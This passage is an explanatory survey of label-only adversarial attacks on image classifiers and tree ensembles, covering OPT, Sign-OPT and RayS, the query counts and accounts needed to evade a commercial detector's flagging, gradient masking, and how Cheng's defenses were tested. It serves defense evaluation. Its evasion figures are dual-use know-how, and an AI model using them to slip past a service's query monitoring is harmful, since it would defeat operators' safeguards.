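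However, the redesigned OPT makes more than 1.6 million harmless queries, about 350 times as many as the original, which would take nearly two years to post at Twitter's limit. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that attacks that minimize Euclidean distortion, as Cheng's do, may not be cost-effective against real security systems. Attacks that limit the largest change to any value did better. Against the commercial detector, a redesigned version of one such attack, RayS, needed 311 queries, 79 of which were flagged, so an attacker would need about twelve accounts.

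The objection is convincing for filters that punish users, but it doesn't apply everywhere. A labeling service that charges the same for every query has no flagged answers. An attacker who owns a device with a model locked inside it may face no penalties either. Debenedetti and colleagues also observe that the live services in earlier decision-only tests don't appear to have monitored queries for inappropriate content. Those tests therefore show only how vulnerable a service is without such monitoring.

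### What hiding the scores buys

Ilyas and colleagues provide the clearest measurement. They attacked one network with three levels of access, each time aiming for a particular wrong label and changing no input value by more than 0.05. With all the scores, the median attack took 11,550 queries. With only the top label and its score, it took 49,624, and with the label alone, 2.7 million. At Clarifai's 2018 prices, those attacks would have cost about $22, $113 and $6,500. A service that shows even one score therefore gives up most of the protection.

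Making an attacker use more queries can count as security. A password protects an account only by taking many guesses to find. But the owner of a password can estimate how many guesses an attacker needs, and can choose a longer password to increase that number. The number of queries a label-only attack needs depends on the best method anyone has found, which can improve without the model's owner knowing. OPT already needed fewer than half as many queries as Ilyas's method in Cheng's comparison, and later attacks need far fewer still. Score-based attacks have probably improved as well, so it is uncertain how many more queries a label-only attack now needs than a score-based one.

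The protection also depends on what the attacker wants. Hiding scores now seems to protect a labeling service very little if any wrong label will do and some visible noise is acceptable. It helps more against an attacker who needs a particular label and a faint change. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, the best targeted attack on Inception-v4 still had an average distortion of 7.4 after 20,000 queries. Hiding scores can also make other defenses more useful, since each extra query the attacker needs is another chance to charge them, detect the attack or suspend the account.

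Nearly all of this evidence concerns images. For text, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write in *LBA* that it is still challenging to produce high-quality adversarial examples from labels with few queries. Cheng's attacks depend on a distance that varies smoothly, and this has no obvious counterpart in text, because an attacker can brighten a pixel very slightly but has to replace a whole word.

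## What does the argument mean for testing defenses?

The number of queries an attack needs matters much less to a researcher testing a model than to an attacker. Testers can send as many queries as their computers can handle, and they usually have the model's weights too. An attack that uses only labels is still useful to them, because some defenses spoil the gradient but leave the adversarial examples in place. An attack that follows the gradient can then fail even when the model is easy to fool.

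### How a defense can look stronger than it is

Researchers usually report a defense's robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still labels correctly when an attack can change each image up to a fixed limit. The most common attack for measuring it is projected gradient descent (PGD), a white-box method that repeatedly steps along the gradient and moves back within the limit whenever it oversteps.

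Gradient masking can make robust accuracy look much too high. For example, a model might take a single input x and return "piano" if x is at least 0.5 and "bagel" otherwise. Its designer adds a defense that rounds x to the nearest tenth before the model receives it. If x moves from 0.42 to 0.421, the model still receives 0.4 and its scores don't change. The gradient is therefore zero, PGD has no direction to follow, and the test counts this input as safe. But 0.45 rounds up to 0.5, which changes the label to "piano". An attacker needs to change x by only 0.03, compared with 0.08 without the defense, so the defense has made this input easier to attack while improving the test result.

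Cheng's method would find the boundary at 0.45 by binary search. It never uses the model's gradient, so a missing or misleading gradient can't stop it.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three ways defenses spoil gradients. Some "shatter" them with steps that have no usable slope, such as rounding. Some randomize the input or the network, so the gradient changes with each calculation. Others pass the input through such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. Decision-only attacks avoid the first and last problems. Randomized defenses are harder to test, because noisy labels disrupt the binary search.

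Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed how common the problem was in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and bypassed seven by working around the spoiled gradients, with a different technique for each of the three types. In the rounding example, a tester could calculate the gradient as though the rounding step weren't there. The paper therefore doesn't show that testers need decision-only attacks. But to use these techniques, a tester must first work out how the defense spoils the gradient, whereas a decision-only attack can reveal a problem without that diagnosis.

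### What RayS found in published defenses

Chen and Gu used a decision-only attack to test defenses in 2020. Their attack, RayS, keeps Cheng's objective, the distance to the boundary in a given direction, but makes the search discrete. Like the later DPAttack, it considers only directions in which every value moves by the same amount. Chen and Gu chose these directions because PGD's solutions mostly have this form when the limit applies to the largest change in any value.

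RayS reverses the direction of change for the whole image, then for each half, each quarter and so on. After each reversal, it uses one query to check whether the new direction produces a wrong label at the shortest distance found so far. If so, a binary search finds the new, shorter distance; otherwise, RayS discards the reversal. Sign-OPT makes the same one-query check but combines the results to estimate a slope. RayS estimates no slope, so the tester has no step size to choose. This helps when testing a defense, because attacks can also fail when their settings are badly chosen. With enough queries, the basic version of RayS reaches a direction that no single reversal can improve, though a better one may exist.

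Chen and Gu first tried RayS on undefended models. On ResNet-50, with changes limited to 0.05 per value and up to 10,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 99.8% of images, compared with 36% for Sign-OPT and 14% for OPT. They note that this doesn't contradict Cheng's results, because Sign-OPT was designed to minimize Euclidean distortion.

They then attacked five published defenses for CIFAR-10, using 1,000 images and up to 40,000 queries per image. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.031, or about eight brightness levels out of 255. One defense was adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated during training. Another was TRADES, a well-known variant that balances robustness against accuracy on ordinary images. The other three were newer methods whose designers claimed the best robust accuracy at the time. The table shows the percentage of images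 that each model labeled correctly. "Margin PGD" is PGD with a different loss, based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. Both versions of PGD took 100 steps.

| Defense | No attack | PGD | Margin PGD | RayS | Sign-OPT | RayS minus PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.4 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 54.0 | 85.1 | +3.4 |
| TRADES | 85.4 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 57.3 | 84.0 | +1.0 |
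| Sensible adversarial training | 91.9 | 60.1 | 57.9 | 42.5 | 88.2 | −17.6 |
| Feature scattering | 91.3 | 70.4 | 54.8 | 44.5 | 87.1 | −25.9 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 91.0 | 75.3 | 68.9 | 46.9 | 84.2 | −28.4 |

RayS did slightly worse than PGD against the two older defenses, as expected of an attack with much less information, but far better against the three newer ones. Adversarial interpolation had looked almost 20 points more robust than TRADES under PGD, but it was about 10 points less robust under RayS.

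The 28-point difference overstates what the labels contributed, because PGD wasn't the best white-box attack on these models. For feature scattering, changing PGD's loss alone lowered robust accuracy by almost 16 points. RayS still lowered robust accuracy much further than margin PGD did on the three newer defenses, by another 10 to 22 points.

Chen and Gu's explanation is that the losses are poor measures of how close an image is to being misclassified. Suppose a model gives "bagel" a probability of 50% for two altered images. In one, "piano" has 49%, while in the other, fifty classes have 1% each. The first image is much closer to a wrong label, but PGD's usual loss is the same for both because it depends only on the 50%. Measuring distance to the boundary avoids this problem.

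Their other results support this explanation. SignHunter, a score-based attack that uses the same loss as PGD, got similar results to PGD without access to the gradient. Square Attack, which also uses scores, came within one point of margin PGD on each of the three newer defenses. If spoiled gradients had been the main problem, these attacks should have done much better than the white-box ones. The weakness of the original tests therefore seems to have come more from the loss than from the gradient, and a decision-only attack uses neither.

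Decision-only attacks can also estimate the average distance to the boundary across all test images, without a fixed limit. RayS found average distances of 0.038 for adversarial training, 0.040 for TRADES, and 0.029 to 0.031 for the newer defenses. Sign-OPT's estimates for the same models were about five to six times as large. The distance for each image is only the shortest the attack found, so a weak attack makes a model look more robust.

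### Models that have no gradient

Gradient boosting decision trees are a natural test for decision-only attacks. Each tree sends an input left or right depending on whether one value exceeds a threshold, and the model adds up the trees' outputs. A tiny change to the input usually changes none of these choices, so gradient-based attacks fail on these models.

In the 2018 preprint, Cheng and colleagues used OPT to attack tree models trained on MNIST and on HIGGS, a set of particle physics measurements. On HIGGS, the average distortion fell from 0.35 after about 4,200 queries to 0.17 after 29,600. On MNIST, it was already 0.61 after 5,100 queries and fell only to 0.55 after 32,200. The MNIST model was 98.1% accurate on ordinary digits, almost as good as the neural network, but OPT fooled it with about half the distortion that the network required.

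Cheng and colleagues wrongly claim that this result "firstly uncovers the vulnerability" of boosted trees. Three years earlier, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, had found boosted trees and random forests extremely easy to fool. They tested seven kinds of model that distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s, and the two tree-based models were the least robust by every measure of distortion. They also cite an earlier attack on tree models, which altered malicious PDF files to escape detection. OPT added an attack on boosted trees that needs only labels, whereas Kantchelian and colleagues assumed full access to the model.

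With full access, they could also find the smallest change that fools the model. The thresholds divide the space of inputs into boxes, and the model's output is constant inside each box. Kantchelian and colleagues turned the search for the nearest box with a different label into an optimization problem that standard software can solve exactly, though this may take a very long time. The solution gives a change that fools the model and shows that no smaller change does.

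Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), two of whom had worked with Cheng on OPT, developed a much faster approximate method in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*. Their attack, which needs the model's structure, starts from an input that the model gets wrong and moves toward the original through neighboring boxes, usually changing the outcome of one tree at a time. They compared it with Sign-OPT and the exact method, in one of the few tests that show how far a decision-only attack ends up from the true minimum.

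| Method | Access | MNIST, average distortion | MNIST, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact method | Full | 0.043 | 32.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues' attack | Full | 0.072 | 0.24 |
| Sign-OPT | Labels | 1.20 | 8.7 |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | Labels | 1.45 | 23.7 |

Sign-OPT's changes were about 28 times as large as necessary, though on a small breast cancer data set they were only 11% larger than necessary. Zhang and colleagues explain that decision-only attacks follow the boundary in small steps and easily get stuck where it is jagged, because reaching a better point would mean first moving farther from the original input. Cheng's approach works on trees, which gradient-based attacks can't handle, but it can greatly overestimate their robustness.

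### What a failed attack leaves open

An adversarial example proves that a model has a weakness, and anyone can check it by running the model on it. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust, because a better attack or a larger budget might have succeeded. Someone who had tested Chen and Gu's five defenses with Sign-OPT alone would have concluded that all of them were at least 84% robust, although other attacks reduced the robust accuracy of each to below 56%. Robust accuracy under any particular attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy.

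A certified bound is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label for a given input, so it sets a minimum distance to the nearest adversarial example. For trees, the exact method gives the best possible bound, but on HIGGS it took 52 minutes per example when size was measured by the largest change in any value. Faster methods prove smaller safe distances. If an attack finds an adversarial example at a distance of 0.07 and a proof rules out any below 0.04, the nearest one is between 0.04 and 0.07 away.

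Decision-only attacks are most useful alongside white-box attacks. If an attack that uses only labels finds adversarial examples where a white-box attack within the same limit does not, the white-box test was inadequate. If it finds fewer than the white-box attack, as RayS did against adversarial training and TRADES, the tester learns little about whether the white-box attack was strong enough.

Nicholas Carlini and other researchers gave similar advice in evaluation guidelines they published in 2019. They recommend white-box attacks adapted to the defense, along with at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that uses only labels. Many researchers now use AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD with different losses, and a third uses gradients to look for the smallest successful change. The fourth is Square Attack, which changes square patches of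 the image at random and keeps the changes that help the attack.

Square Attack doesn't need gradients, but it needs scores to decide which changes help. Chen and Gu correctly list it with the attacks that use scores, though Li, Cheng and colleagues class it as decision-based in their 2021 review. AutoAttack therefore has Square Attack as a safeguard against spoiled gradients, but it has no attack that works from labels alone. In Chen and Gu's tests, the three newer defenses looked 11 to 22 points more robust under Square Attack alone than under RayS.

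### How Cheng tested his own defenses

Cheng has also designed defenses, but he didn't test the two main ones with label-only attacks when he introduced them. *CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) adjusts adversarial training so that each training image gets its own limit on distortion, and a label that is less certain when that limit is larger. The paper reports 73.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, compared with 58.6% for the best earlier method in its table. It cites OPT and Sign-OPT and describes label-only attacks as similar in quality to white-box ones, but its own tests consist of white-box attacks, a transfer attack and plots of the loss around an image.

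One of their results resembles the pattern in Chen and Gu's table. The basic version of CAT scored 73.4% under PGD but only 61.9% under an attack with Carlini and Wagner's margin loss. Cheng and colleagues observe that training with softened labels tends to help more against PGD than against this attack, so they add the margin loss to the training, which raises the second figure to 71.7%. This could be a real improvement, or the model could have become harder to attack with that particular loss. A strong attack that uses neither loss would help decide between these explanations. In the version published at IJCAI in 2022, Cheng and colleagues report the same headline results of 73% and 71%.

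Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Progressing Robust Training*, train a network without adversarial examples. They soften the labels adaptively during training, add random noise to the images and blend pairs of images. On a large CIFAR-10 network, they report 64.3% robust accuracy after 200 steps of PGD, compared with 56.0% for TRADES. They ran PGD for up to 500 steps and restarted it from as many as ten random points. For what appears to be the same test, with 100 steps and ten restarts, they report 64.3% in the main text and 61.2% in the appendix.

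The extra steps were worth running. With the softened labels alone, a smaller network's robust accuracy fell from 29.6% after 20 steps of PGD to 9.8% after 100. With all three techniques, it fell only from about 62% to 59%, which suggests that the full method's robustness isn't just a result of stopping the attack too early.

Both papers check for spoiled gradients using adversarial examples made on an undefended network. Fooling the defended model more often than PGD did would have been a sign of masking. These examples didn't, but the test is too weak to be reassuring. Even the ordinary adversarially trained network classified 85.8% of the transferred images correctly, although PGD reduced its accuracy to about 45%.

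Cheng's own attacks might not have helped much. Both defenses limit the largest change to any value, and under that limit Sign-OPT had little success against any of the five models that Chen and Gu tested. RayS would have been a more informative check, but it appeared in August 2020, six months after the CAT preprint and four months before the preprint on self-progressing training.

Cheng has since worked on defenses against backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. He co-wrote a NeurIPS 2024 paper on the "superficial safety" of such defenses, according to ML Anthology's *Cheng, Minhao*. The phrase would also suit a defense that masks gradients. But backdoors are a separate problem, and testing for them doesn't depend on finding the nearest decision boundary.
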